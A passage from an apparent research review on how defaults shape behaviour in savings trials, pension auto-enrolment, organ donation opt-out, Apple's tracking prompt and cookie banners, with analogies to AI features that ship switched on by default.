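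DellaVigna and Linos also apply the definition of a default strictly, which is useful for AI features. A clinic that books someone a flu vaccination has not set a default in their sense, because a person who stays at home remains unvaccinated. Gmail's automatic summaries do count, but "Help me write" is closer to the booked appointment because it runs only when prompted. Even if switching it on by default greatly increased the number of people who have the button, it would not necessarily do the same for the number who use it.

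### Time to decide

White and colleagues argue that people rely on defaults when they have little time. In one of their experiments, 122 people earned a 10-cent bonus and then learned about a children's cancer charity. Half would donate the bonus unless they clicked a smiley face, and the other half would donate only if they clicked it. The researchers recorded how long each person took. In three later experiments they controlled the time, sometimes allowing only two seconds.

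Across these experiments and several pilots, the default had more influence when people decided quickly and little or no advantage when they took longer. The pattern appeared even when participants did not know their time was limited, and White and colleagues also found it in a preregistered study of a nationally representative sample.

However, the rerun by Peng and colleagues found no significant link between response time and the default effect for either organ donation or electricity. Dinner and colleagues' light bulb research and an experiment on hotel amenities found none either. White and colleagues reply that nobody in the light bulb and hotel studies had to decide quickly. Even the fast group took about 20 seconds in the light bulb experiment, and both groups in the hotel experiment took close to five minutes.

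Under the two-second limit, someone who reads slowly may fail to click in time, and the default then takes effect whatever the person wanted. White and colleagues accept this as one way that time could matter, but it makes the result less informative about decisions without a deadline.

Pension enrolment is the clearest difficulty for the theory. Employees usually have weeks or months to decide, yet White and colleagues themselves list a study in which 86% of new employees joined a plan under opt-out and about 50% under opt-in. This may be because people do not always spend the available time thinking about the decision. Laboratory participants who get longer have nothing to do but consider the question, whereas an employee with a month to decide, or a user with no deadline for changing an AI setting, may never think about it. The laboratory finding therefore gives little reason to expect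 default effects to fade just because software users can change a setting whenever they like.

### Experiments with real consequences

Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani's savings trial in Afghanistan shows how strongly a default can affect what people do with their own wages. The researchers assigned employees a starting contribution rate of zero or 5% of salary, and randomly varied whether the employer matched none, 25% or 50% of what they put in. Starting employees at 5% raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as the 50% match did.

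The 50% match gave an employee who saved 5% of salary another 2.5% of salary. The default was as effective as that payment and cost the employer almost nothing. Prompts did much less, apart from the financial consultation described in the previous section. The trial is probably a better guide to the strength of defaults than an imaginary donation decision, but it took place in one company, among employees who had agreed to take part in a study about saving.

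Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment with American desktop users, most of whom used Google. They tested three ways of moving Google users to Bing. Requiring people to make an active choice between search engines raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. When they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, 33% of those who accepted preferred to keep using Bing afterwards. When they changed the default to Bing, many users did not switch back.

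The active choice removed most of the effort of switching, yet very few people switched, which suggests that most users preferred Google, or at least believed it was better. Being paid to use Bing for two weeks changed some of those beliefs. However, people who accepted the money may have been more open to Bing than those who refused, in which case the 33% would not apply to everyone. People who stayed with Bing after the default changed seem to have done so partly through inattention, and may have preferred Google when asked, but not enough to change the setting back.

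Allcott and colleagues use a model to estimate that correcting people's beliefs and removing the obstacles to switching would together raise Bing's share by 15 points. That estimate depends more on the model's assumptions than the experimental results do. The experimental results still show that the same population responded very differently depending on whether the researchers asked a question or changed the setting.

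An active choice about an AI feature would similarly reflect what people already believe about it. People who have never seen a useful summary may decline the feature, though some of them might have kept it after a two-week trial. A company could cite this as a reason to ship the feature switched on. But the same experiment shows that leaving a new setting in place is weak evidence that people have come to prefer it, since some simply do not switch back. Asking people at the end of a trial whether to keep the feature would distinguish those who want it from those who just haven't switched it off better than leaving it on without asking.

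### From these experiments to AI features

None of the experiments described here varied the default for an AI feature, so applying their results to AI features means estimating by analogy. Some of the analogies suggest a large effect, because software is a consumer product and few people will spend much time on the setting.

The online experiments may understate the effect because they showed every participant the question. In terms of the product in the previous section, the share who notice was close to 100%, and participants could refuse with a single click. Far fewer people see a company's blog post announcing an AI setting.

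The effect could also be smaller. Users who distrust the company may react as the sceptical consumers did, and the 2025 rerun shows that even a well-known default effect can almost disappear with different participants or in a different period.

A company could measure the effect of a default by turning the feature on for a randomly chosen half of its users and leaving it off for the rest. It would wait some months before comparing how many in each group had the feature on, because people who postpone switching would distort an early count. Asking both groups whether they knew their setting would show how much of the gap came from people who had never noticed it.

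## Pension and organ donation defaults after the rules changed

Employers and governments have changed pension and organ donation defaults for millions of people. Each change is a natural experiment, in which a real event such as a new law or company policy lets researchers compare similar people under two defaults. The comparison is rougher than in a randomised trial because the two groups may also differ in other ways. But researchers have followed some of these changes for years, so they can see what people did later and whether the change achieved its purpose.

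### Joining a pension plan

The usual workplace pension in the United States is a 401(k) plan, an account into which employees pay a percentage of their salary. Many employers add a matching contribution. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs employees up at a preset rate, but they can change the rate or leave the plan.

Madrian and Shea published the best-known study of automatic enrolment in 2001, after a large American company introduced it. Among people who had worked there for 3 to 15 months, participation rose from 37% to 86%, according to Beshears and colleagues, whose team includes Madrian. Other accounts put participation under the opt-in rule at about half, which still implies a default effect of more than 35 percentage points. Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled employees had changed neither their contribution rate nor their investments.

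Later studies of other large employers found that the default effect shrank over time. Six months after people were hired, participation was 50 to 67 percentage points higher under automatic enrolment than under opt-in. After three years the difference was 31 to 34 points, because employees under opt-in had kept joining.

The preset rate also affects how much employees contribute. One company raised its default contribution from 3% to 6% of salary, the lowest rate that earned the full employer match. Under the 3% default, 28% of employees were contributing 3% and 24% were contributing 6% after 15 to 24 months. Under the 6% default, 4% were contributing 3% and 49% were contributing 6%. About a quarter of the workforce had apparently passed up matching money because the company had set the default at 3%.

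### How the savings gain shrinks

Automatic enrolment in a pension plan adds much less to people's retirement savings than the participation figures suggest. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference at nine American firms that changed their defaults between 2005 and 2011. The changes applied only to new employees, so the paper compared 62,430 people hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Four firms introduced automatic enrolment alone. Two already had it and added automatic escalation, which raises an employee's contribution by 1% of pay each year unless the employee objects. Three introduced both together.

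For each person, the researchers calculated the steady contribution rate that would have produced the balance left after the person had changed jobs and made any withdrawals. With investment returns fixed at 5% a year, the rate is

c = 12 × (1.05^(1/12) − 1) ÷ (1.05^(T/12) − 1) × b,

where T is the number of months the person worked at the firm and b is the remaining balance, including employer contributions, as a fraction of annual salary. Someone who leaves after two years with 6% of a year's salary in the account has a rate of about 2.9%. Someone who leaves and cashes out the whole account has a rate of zero, however faithfully they contributed.

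At the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, the estimated gain fell each time the researchers accounted for another feature of real careers. The figures below come from Beshears and colleagues' summary of the work.

| What the estimate takes into account | Gain in saving, as a share of pay |
|---|---|
| First year's contributions, projected forward | 2.2% |
| Actual contributions over five years | 1.8% |
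| Employer money that people lose by leaving early | 1.5% |
| Withdrawals | 0.6% |

The fall from 2.2% to 1.8% happened mostly because employees who had to sign up for themselves raised their contributions faster in later years than those the firm had enrolled. Employees were also less passive than the usual account of defaults implies. At these firms, about half of those still employed after five years had changed their rate at least twice. The firm with the highest default, 5% of pay, had one of the smallest gains. Its employees were already keen savers, and the default seems to have kept some of them below the rate they would otherwise have chosen.

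Job changes reduce the gain further. In the plans run by Vanguard, a large American investment company, 29% of new employees leave within one year and 52% within three. Some leave before automatic enrolment takes effect. At one of the nine firms, about 20% of new employees had left by the fourth month, when they first became eligible for the plan. Many others lose the employer's contributions because they leave before completing the minimum service often required to keep them. At four of the nine firms, anyone who left before completing three years lost all of them.

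Withdrawals account for more than half of the total fall. Employees who leave a firm can take their balance in cash, although they pay income tax on it and, if they are under 59½, usually a 10% penalty. On average, they withdrew 42% of the money. Employers could close accounts holding less than $1,000 without asking and send the former employee a cheque. Nearly all the money in those accounts left the pension system. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so the people it brought in withdrew a larger share than employees under opt-in.

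A small difference in withdrawals can remove much of the gain from automatic enrolment. In an invented example, employees save 5% of pay under opt-in and 6.5% under automatic enrolment, a gain of 1.5 points. If both groups withdraw 40% of their savings on leaving, the gain shrinks to 0.9 points. If the automatically enrolled group withdraws 45% instead, it keeps just under 3.6% of pay while the opt-in group keeps 3%, and the gain falls by about another third, to about 0.6 points.

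Fewer people end up with savings than the participation rate suggests. Across the firms with automatic enrolment, the default cut the share of employees who had saved nothing by 25 percentage points before accounting for withdrawals and lost employer contributions, and by 12 points after.

A gain of 0.6% of pay is still a 19% increase on what the average employee saved under opt-in. Not every withdrawal is a mistake, since someone between jobs may need the money more than a slightly larger pension. The main weakness of the estimate is its small and selective sample. Choi and colleagues found 86 changes of this kind but could use only nine, and at one firm the gain before adjustment was slightly negative. They also had to assume that people behave the same way in every later job. However, records from far larger groups show similar behaviour. Among more than two million people in plans run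 by the administrator Alight, 40% of those who left an employer cashed out everything. Choi and colleagues also assumed that money moved to another retirement account stays there for good, which probably makes the default look better than it is.

### Accepting automatic increases

Automatic escalation added even less. The December 2024 revision puts the gain at 0.2% of pay at the two firms that introduced it on top of automatic enrolment. The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* uses an earlier version's estimate of 0.3%.

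Earlier research had suggested that about 85% of employees accept escalation when it is the default. But those researchers had mostly counted the people who opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions rose on that date. At the five firms with escalation, the contribution rate rose on the first date for only 40% of the employees still there. In a larger set of 21 plans, 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third.

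Many employees who accepted automatic increases would have raised their contributions anyway. Contribution rates rose almost as quickly among employees without automatic escalation, so attributing every accepted increase to the default would overstate its effect.

The 0.2% figure is the least certain of the main results because it comes from two firms where unusually few employees accepted the increases. In Vanguard's plans, about 60% of employees accept each of the first three increases. When Choi and colleagues substituted Vanguard's rates, the gain rose to 0.9% of pay. This generously assumes that none of the additional people would have raised their contributions without the default. Choi and colleagues suspect that employees in their own sample noticed each increase more. If so, a default that repeatedly makes visible changes gives people repeated chances to refuse it.

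### Pension defaults required by law

Since 2012, UK law has required employers to enrol eligible staff automatically in a workplace pension. *Workplace pension participation and savings trends statistics* (2025), from the Department for Work and Pensions, defines eligible staff as those who earn more than £10,000 a year and are between 22 and State Pension age. Among eligible private-sector staff, the share saving in a workplace pension rose from just over 40% in 2012 to 89% in 2024, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies report *Automatic enrolment*. Among all eligible employees, 22.6 million people, or 90%, were saving in 2025, according to government figures reported in Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher*.

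About 11–12% of new savers opted out in the latest year, compared with 8–10% in DWP's *Workplace pension participation and savings trends of eligible employees* (2025). DWP's *Workplace pension participation and savings trends* (2026), published in July, also reports a rise in people who stop saving later, but describes both groups as small relative to the eligible population. The legal duty to enrol staff has worked less well at the smallest employers. Only about 55% of eligible private-sector employees at firms with fewer than five staff are saving, and that figure does not separate people who opted out from people whose employers never enrolled them.

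A British employee who opts out of a workplace pension gives up the employer's contribution, so the default is not the only reason to stay in. Opt-outs did not increase significantly as the legal minimum contribution rose in stages from 2% to 8% of pay, but the employer's part of that minimum also rose, from 1% to 3%. Evidence from an American firm suggests that the default is still the main reason people stay in. When that firm stopped matching contributions but kept automatic enrolment, participation fell by only 8 percentage points.

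British savings have risen too. Eligible employees and their employers put £166.1 billion into workplace pensions in 2025, £63.5 billion more than in 2012 after inflation. Part of the increase came from more people becoming eligible, since the £10,000 threshold has stayed the same while pay has risen. Savers in most countries with accounts of this kind cannot readily withdraw the money before retirement, so early withdrawals, which erased most of the gain at the American firms, should matter much less there.

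Borrowing offsets some of the saving from automatic enrolment. Beshears and colleagues studied British employers with fewer than 30 staff, after the government had randomly assigned them different dates for starting automatic enrolment. Each additional month under the policy raised pension contributions by £32 to £38 and unsecured debt by £7, about a fifth as much. Employees also became less likely to default on loans and slightly more likely to have a mortgage, so the overall effect on their wealth is hard to judge.

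Participation of 90% has not ensured that people save enough for retirement. The UK Pensions Commission, which is reviewing the system, estimates that 15 million people are saving too little (UK government, *Britain is undersaving for retirement warns Pensions Commission*, May 2026). One pensions researcher quoted in Pensions Age wants the minimum contribution to rise from 8% to 12% of pay.

The United States has applied a similar rule only to new plans. The SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 requires most plans set up on or after December 29, 2022 to enrol staff automatically, starting with the 2025 plan year. Draft rules from the tax authority, the IRS (2025), set the starting contribution at 3% of pay or more and require it to rise automatically unless the employee opts out. A final version has gone to the White House budget office for review, according to FuturePlan's *Automatic Enrollment Final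 Rule at OMB*. The Act therefore requires both policies that Choi and colleagues studied, automatic enrolment and automatic contribution increases. They needed five years of records for most of their calculations, so researchers cannot make a comparable assessment of the Act before about 2030.

### Ninety-eight per cent and fifteen per cent

Johnson and Goldstein published their online experiment on organ donation with a comparison of real countries that became one of the best-known results in research on defaults. An average of 98% of people counted as donors in seven European countries with opt-out, compared with about 15% in four with opt-in. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) explain in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* that the 98% is the share who had not opted out, including people who had never heard of the rule, while the 15% is the share who had signed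 up.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared actual donations in 17 European countries between 1991 and 2001. After they adjusted for factors such as health care infrastructure and education, donation rates were 16% higher under opt-out, whereas the share of people on record as donors was more than six times as high.

In their review *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019) found 14 studies that compared donation or transplant rates between countries over several years. On average, countries with opt-out had about 30% more donations. The review concludes that opt-out raises registration, donation and transplant rates, provided that governments also support families and hospitals.

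The evidence for the 30% figure is uneven. Five of the 14 studies did not adjust for other differences between countries, and one of those five compared a single American hospital with a single Austrian one. Two studies found no observable difference, and another found a difference that could have been due to chance. The better-controlled studies mostly found increases of 13% to 43%, which are hard to dismiss. But countries that adopt opt-out may also have better-organised transplant services or more favourable attitudes, and researchers can adjust only for differences they can measure.

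Comparing a country with its own past avoids some of these problems. The earliest studies of this kind reported that kidney donations roughly doubled in Belgium after its 1986 law and rose by 565% in Singapore after a 1987 law. These studies were small and did not control for improvements in transplant medicine during the same period. In Chile, donations fell by 29% in the two years after the country adopted opt-out in 2010.

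### What happened when countries switched

Dallacker and colleagues set out to separate the effect of the law from trends that had already begun. They collected the number of deceased donors each year in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, all of which moved from opt-in to opt-out, with records running from between 1988 and 2000 to 2022. In simplified form, their model is

log odds of donation = country's starting level + country's trend × years + effect of opt-out + effect of the pandemic.

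The model gives each country its own starting level and trend, so lasting differences in religion or health care between countries do not distort the estimate. If the law worked, donations should jump above the trend once it took effect. The researchers used Bayesian methods, which compare how well the data fit a model with a given term and one without it.

Donations did not jump after the switch. The odds of donation grew by about 2.7% a year both before and after it. The law was associated with a 1.7% fall, with a range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. The data favoured the model without a policy effect by about 160 to one. That ratio depends partly on the range of effects the researchers considered plausible beforehand, but halving or doubling that range did not change the conclusion. A separate test for a gradual effect found no change in the growth rate.

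Five countries is a small sample. Dallacker and colleagues identified 39 countries that had switched in time, but most had done so before reliable records began, and in others doctors had presumed consent before the law allowed it. The five may therefore not be typical. The study also did not compare them with countries that kept opt-in. If donations slowed everywhere in the years after a switch, the slowdown would wrongly appear to be an effect of the law.

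Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared donation from 2000 to 2023 in six countries that switched to opt-out (Slovakia, Argentina, Wales, England, the Netherlands and Scotland) and 18 that kept opt-in. They took the change in each country that switched and subtracted the change over the same years in the countries that did not. By this measure, deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people, or 7%, but chance could explain the increase. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 18%.

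The two studies overlap only in Argentina and Wales and use different methods, but both are consistent with a small increase in deceased donors, and neither supports an increase of 30%. They are better evidence on the effect of switching than comparisons between countries that have always had different rules.

Güntürkün and colleagues also found a drop in living donors after the switch to opt-out, an effect the earlier debate had mostly ignored. The number of living donors, who typically give one kidney, fell by 4.59 per million people, or 29%. The researchers call this crowding out and attribute it to a belief that the new law has solved the shortage. A survey of 435 people in Germany (opt-in) and Austria (opt-out) and three randomised experiments linked opt-out to a stronger belief that there are already enough organs and to less willingness to donate while alive.

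That explanation can account for only part of the fall. People became less willing to give to friends or strangers, but such gifts made up only about 10% of living kidney donations in Britain in 2019–20 and 7% in the United States in 2021, so losing all of them would not produce a drop of 29%. The pandemic may also have contributed, because three of the six countries switched between May 2020 and March 2021, when it was disrupting hospitals. A living donor's operation can usually wait, and the subtraction removes only the disruption that these countries shared with those that kept opt-in. But living donation fell in every country that switched, including those that did so long before the pandemic, and the result held up in the researchers' further checks.

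When the Netherlands adopted opt-out organ donation, many registered donors unexpectedly changed their status to non-donor. Brazil adopted opt-out in 1997 and repealed it a year later, after some people came to fear that doctors would put harvesting organs ahead of saving patients. Critics also worried that poor and illiterate people would find it harder to opt out.

### Relatives and hospitals

Most opt-out countries still ask the family. Steffel and colleagues report that relatives almost always make the final decision, officially or in practice. The law or normal practice requires their agreement in Chile, Sweden and Wales, three of the five countries that Dallacker and colleagues studied, so the default alone did little to determine whether organs were donated there. Austria is an exception, because doctors can remove organs without consulting the family if the person had not opted out.

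Opt-out can even make the family's decision harder. Someone who signed a register has left evidence of what they wanted, but someone who failed to opt out has left almost none. Suppose a country has 100 potential donors, with 15 registered under opt-in. If families agree for 90% of the registered and for 55% of the others, about 60 people donate. Now suppose that the country switches and two of the 100 opt out. If families agree for 55% of the remaining 98, only 54 donate. Families would have to agree in more than 61% of cases merely to keep donations where they were, although the number recorded as donors had risen from 15 to 98. (The figures are invented.)

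Family refusals of organ donation increased in Chile after the default changed, but not in Wales. Dallacker and colleagues cite a multi-country estimate that changing the default alone would increase the number of organs recovered by at most 5% where families' wishes prevail.

How hospitals approach families can matter more than the default. In one study of cornea donation, 82% of families agreed when staff asked them in person and 55% when staff telephoned. Families agree more often when a trained coordinator has explained brain death to them. A hospital also has to recognise a potential donor in time and have surgeons and an operating theatre available. Spain, which has the world's highest donation rate, adopted opt-out in 1979, but donations began to rise only about ten years later, after it had built a national network of transplant coordinators and trained staff.

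### Recorded status and outcome

In both organ donation and American pensions, a default reliably changes a person's recorded status, such as whether they are registered or enrolled. It changes the outcome much less reliably, because other people or later decisions also affect it. Relatives and hospitals intervene before organs are donated. Contributions to a 401(k) begin at once, but afterwards employees who weren't automatically enrolled catch up, and people change jobs or cash out.

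The gap therefore depends on how many later decisions can undo the default, and how easily. For participation alone, British pensions fall between American pensions and organ donation on this measure, but British savings should last better because the money is harder to withdraw.

The effect of active choice also depends on what happens to people who do not answer. Carroll and colleagues studied a company that required new employees to decide about its pension plan by a deadline. Participation after three months was 28 percentage points higher than under opt-in, a level that opt-in took two and a half years to reach. When California began asking people directly whether they wanted to be organ donors, registrations fell by two to three percentage points relative to comparable states. Californians could decline to answer, and the state treated those who did as non-donors by default. The result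 in Virginia was similar.

### How far the comparison with AI features reaches

Anyone who concluded from organ donation in Chile or Sweden that defaults matter little in practice would badly underestimate exposure to an AI feature. Once GitHub sets training to on, collection starts the next time the person uses Copilot, and nobody else has to agree. Gmail likewise condenses a long thread without asking the recipient or the people who wrote the messages. Neither feature can be stopped by anything like a relative who refuses or a hospital that lacks a surgeon, so exposure should follow recorded status closely.

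Pensions are a closer match than organ donation for AI features that ship switched on, because pension contributions also start automatically. Catching up probably happens with AI features too. Under opt-in, some people who start without summaries would find them and turn them on later, so the default effect after three months may overstate the effect after three years. Catching up should be rarer for training on personal data, because few people have a reason of their own to turn it on.

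Only some AI features have an equivalent of the withdrawals that removed most of the gain from American pension defaults. Opting out of training usually protects only later data, so the default's effect on how much data a company holds should grow with time.

Acceptance of automatic increases in pension contributions appeared to be 85% when researchers counted refusals before the first increase, but 40% when they checked on the day it took effect. Companies also add new functions to settings people have already accepted, as Google did when it gave automatic summaries to Gmail users whose smart features were on. A low opt-out rate before a function starts may be a poor guide to how many people will keep it once they see it. This applies mainly to visible changes, because employees notice a smaller payslip but have no similar signal that a model is training on their work.

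Features that run only when prompted, such as "Help me write", can also be switched on for far more people than use them or benefit from them. When a company announces how many accounts have an assistant switched on, the figure is similar to the 98% of Europeans recorded as donors, and it is weak evidence of use or benefit.

The British pension opt-out rate of 11–12% does not directly predict how many GitHub users will opt out of AI training. GitHub users who opt out lose nothing comparable to the employer's contribution that employees give up when they leave a pension, so they should opt out more often. Lower awareness of the AI setting would have the opposite effect, and we cannot tell from pension research which effect is stronger.

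Relatives weaken the organ donation default because they can refuse before anything irreversible happens. Most default-on features give no such power to bystanders, such as the sender of an email that the recipient's AI summarises. At work, an administrator can sometimes refuse, but only if the feature waits for approval. If the administrator can only switch it off after it starts, it has already processed the data.

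## What people did when privacy defaults changed

Privacy settings resemble AI features more closely than pensions or organ donation do. They are software switches that take effect at once, and the company that chooses the default usually gains when people keep it. Phones and websites also log people's choices, so researchers can study these settings on a far larger scale than in most experiments.

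### Apple's compulsory question

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a random number that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Until April 2021, apps could read this number unless the phone's owner had turned on "Limit Ad Tracking" in the settings. Apple reversed the default in an update released on April 26, 2021. Apps now get the number only if they show a standard prompt asking to track the person across other companies' apps and websites, and the person chooses "Allow" rather than "Ask App Not to Track".

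Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured the effect of Apple's switch to opt-in tracking using records from a platform that buys advertising space on phones. The records cover about 30 billion ad impressions a day in 19 countries. In the United States, the trackable share of ad traffic on Apple devices fell from 73% in the weeks before the switch to 18% between October 2021 and March 2022. The share stayed near 94% on Android phones, where Google kept an opt-out, so a general shift in attitudes probably doesn't explain the drop.

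Kraft and colleagues also broke down the American figures for the first and last days of their data. Each percentage in the table is a share of the traffic left after the row above.

| Step | April 1, 2021 | March 31, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| From adults (apps may not track children) | 93% | 93% |
| From people who had not used the switch in the phone's settings | 79% | 54% |
| From people whom the app had asked | no question needed | 93% |
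| From people who allowed tracking | no question needed | 36% |
| Trackable share of all Apple ad traffic | 74% | 17% |

The second row shows a change that Apple's new rule did not require. The switch in the settings still exists, but it now stops apps from asking at all. The share of adult traffic from people who had used it rose from 21% to 46% in a year. Kraft and colleagues suggest that people may have become annoyed by answering one prompt after another. Or the people who care most about privacy may have used the switch, leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. If so, the share of all users who would agree to tracking is lower than the 36% who allowed it when asked.

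The effect varied between countries. The trackable share fell by about 24 points in Indonesia, by 59 points in the most affected country and by 46 points on average. (The paper's summary gives the Indonesian figure as the average, apparently by mistake.)

The 55-point fall in the United States reflects more than the change in default. Apple also made people answer a question and chose its wording, including the phrase "track your activity", which an advertiser would not have picked. The figures count ad impressions, so a person who plays free games for hours counts for more than one who rarely opens an app.

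The new default was expensive for companies that sell advertising. Advertisers paid 51% more to reach a trackable American phone than an untrackable one, and Kraft and colleagues estimate that app publishers' advertising revenue from American Apple users fell by 21%. They calculated a loss of $9.5 billion a year for Meta, close to the $10 billion Meta had claimed. One of the three researchers runs a mobile advertising company. The revenue estimates, unlike the finding that tracking fell, assume that the price gap of February 2022 also applied before the change.

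### Why the Apple figures disagree

Published figures for the share of people who accept tracking on iPhones range from 4% to 50%. Flurry, an analytics firm, put the share at 12% worldwide and 4% in the United States on May 7, 2021, according to SlashGear's *Ad Networks Were Right To Be Horrified By Apple's App Tracking Rules*. That July, IAPP (2021), an association of privacy professionals, cited an estimate of 25% from another firm, Branch. AppsFlyer (2025), which sells advertising measurement, reported that 50% of users worldwide now consent.

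Much of this disagreement may come from the firms using different denominators. In the American data for March 2022, 36% of those asked allowed tracking, but only 17% of all Apple traffic was trackable, because children, people who had blocked the prompts and people whom apps had not asked all count as untrackable. AppsFlyer does not state whether its 50% refers to all users or only to those who saw a prompt. If it covers only the latter, it is compatible with the estimate by Kraft and colleagues that about 28% of traffic was trackable in an average country in April 2023. Timing also matters, since Flurry's figures come from eleven days after the update.

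Some studies count apps instead of people. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), by Kollnig and colleagues, compared versions of 1,759 British iPhone apps from before and after the change. According to Kraft and colleagues, the share of apps that could read the advertising identifier fell from 50.8% to 24.7%. That figure counts an app with a thousand users the same as one with ten million, so it describes what app makers did more than what users experienced. Similarly, a company's report that a certain percentage of users "accept" an AI feature means little unless readers know whether the percentage is of all users, those who saw a notice or those who answered one.

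### Pre-ticked boxes on cookie banners

Cookies are small files that websites store in a browser, and advertisers can use them to track people across sites. European law requires consent for cookies that a site does not strictly need, and a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. Websites ask for consent through banners, and the designs vary enough for researchers to compare them.

Utz, Degeling and colleagues ran three experiments on 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site for *(Un)informed Consent* (2019). In the second, 36,530 visitors each saw one of nine banners. One banner listed types of cookie, such as analytics and marketing, with a box for each. When the boxes were already ticked, 83.55% of the 1,380 visitors who answered accepted everything. When the boxes were empty, only two of 1,239 (0.16%) did.

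That 83-point gap is as large as the well-known gap in recorded organ donors between opt-out and opt-in countries, but it is weak evidence of what visitors wanted. People who pressed "Submit" just to clear the screen counted as accepting everything under one design and refusing everything under the other. In a follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 respondents who had clicked on the banner said they did so because it annoyed them. A banner with plain "Accept" and "Decline" buttons drew more acceptances than refusals, so the visitors were not all opposed to cookies.

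Most visitors never responded to the privacy banner. Among everyone who saw it, about 30% of people on phones and 10% on computers accepted everything when the boxes were pre-ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes were empty. How a site treats silence therefore matters more than whether the boxes are pre-ticked, because a site that counts silence as agreement can add the large group who ignored the banner to those who accepted.

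The position of a banner affects how many people respond to it. In their first experiment, with 14,135 visitors, Utz and colleagues found that 37.1% responded to a banner in the bottom-left corner and 2.9% to a bar across the top. They think the corner banner got more responses because it covered text that people were trying to read.

The experiment used only one German site, so Utz and colleagues compared their results with 3 million records from Cookiebot, which supplies banners to other sites. Across about 2,000 websites, 98.84% of people who answered the banner accepted everything when the boxes were pre-ticked, compared with 5.59% when they were empty. The gap is larger than in the experiment, but these sites had not assigned the designs at random, and some made certain cookies impossible to refuse.

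### Hiding the refusal

A banner can also steer people by making refusal take more clicks. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) collected the designs of 680 banners on popular British websites in September 2019. Half had no button for rejecting everything, and only 12.6% let people reject as easily as accept. More than half pre-ticked optional boxes. Only 11.8% met three minimum conditions that the researchers drew from European law: consent by a clear action, refusal as easy as acceptance, and no pre-ticked boxes.

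The same team then asked 40 people in the United States to install a browser extension that showed them banners during their normal browsing. Each participant saw eight designs, four times each. Moving the "reject all" button off the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing the purposes of data collection on the first page lowered acceptance by 9 points, and listing the companies that would receive the data there lowered it by 20. In 93% of interactions, people never went beyond the first page.

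Blocking the page made no difference to how many people accepted, but people ignored the banner 3.6 times as often when they could still use the page. Afterwards, 11 participants disagreed to some degree that their answers matched the privacy settings they wanted. The sample was small, young and mostly university-educated, recruited largely through a computer science mailing list. Nouwens and colleagues regard this sample as a best case, since such people should understand the banners better than most.

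Records from real websites show a similar pattern. In more than 4 million interactions with cookie banners over three months, 1–4% of visitors refused cookies when refusing took more than one click, and about 21% did when a "Reject All" button let them refuse in one. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024), which analyses millions of interactions on thousands of websites, found that more than 60% of users do not consent when a banner offers a one-click refusal. That figure may include people who close or ignore the banner as well as those who refuse.

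*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026), which tracked 11,364 websites from September 2018 to September 2024, reports a steady rise in the number with a banner and a shift towards banners that let people refuse as well as accept. The 2019 results are therefore better evidence of a design's effect than of what the web is like today.

### The newest field experiment

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) tested cookie banners on 563 American adults. Participants installed a browser extension that showed one of six banners at random when they reached a new site. They first visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. When it could, the extension passed their choices on to the websites, so the choices had real consequences.

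When a banner showed all the options and emphasised none, people browsing normally accepted everything 61% of the time, rejected everything 14% of the time, and closed the banner without choosing 22% of the time. Hiding the "reject" button behind another click cut rejections by 9 points, about two-thirds, and raised acceptance by 5. Hiding the "accept" button cut acceptance by 43 points, and most of those people closed the banner instead. Changing the order or colour of the buttons changed acceptance by less than 4 points.

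These effects are smaller than the 22 to 23 points that Nouwens and colleagues found, partly because fewer people wanted to refuse. That may reflect the sample, since people willing to install software that records their browsing for $7.50 are probably less worried about privacy than most. Farronato and colleagues also note that acceptance is higher than on Apple's prompt. They suggest that Apple's wording discourages sharing and that data from phones, such as location, may feel more sensitive.

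People were most often wrong about what closing a cookie banner does. Just over half of the participants (52.2%) believed it meant refusing cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. After adjusting for what each person thought closing would do, the researchers estimate that about 30% meant to refuse, twice the share who clicked "reject". On a site that treats closing as acceptance, about half of the people who meant to refuse would have been tracked. People could make the same mistake with an AI feature if they close its announcement and assume they have declined it.

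The study also supports one argument for opt-out. Farronato and colleagues used a model of people's choices to estimate which policy would leave users best off. Among designs that ask on every site, the best one showed all the options clearly and counted closing the banner as acceptance, because most people accept when nothing steers them. This design beat the typical American one by about $0.60 per user per week. A single choice in the browser added another $3.70, mostly because people would no longer spend seven seconds on each banner.

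This result applies to AI features only where most people would say yes to a neutral question. The model also leaves out how one person's data affects others, who for AI features include bystanders.

### Two opt-outs outside the browser

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 gave Americans a right to stop banks and other financial companies from sharing their personal information with unaffiliated firms. The companies had to send customers a privacy notice explaining how to opt out, and most customers received their first notices by mid-2001. About 5% or fewer opted out, and one estimate was as low as 0.5%. The notices were long and legalistic, and opting out usually meant making a phone call or mailing a form. Even customers who opted out could not stop much of the sharing between companies in the same group. The low rate could mean that customers did not mind the sharing, but it could equally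 mean that they had not read the notices.

Australia had a much higher opt-out rate when it moved its national electronic health record, My Health Record, to opt-out. About 6 million people, roughly a quarter of the population, had registered under the earlier opt-in system. In 2016 the government tried opt-out in two regions with about a million residents, and 1.9% opted out. It then announced that everyone else would get a record unless they opted out during a period starting in July 2018. Doctors, politicians and privacy campaigners argued about security and police access, and some urged people to leave. Parliament tightened the rules on access, and the government extended the deadline twice, to the end of January 2019. By then about 2.5 million people, or 9.9%, had opted out.

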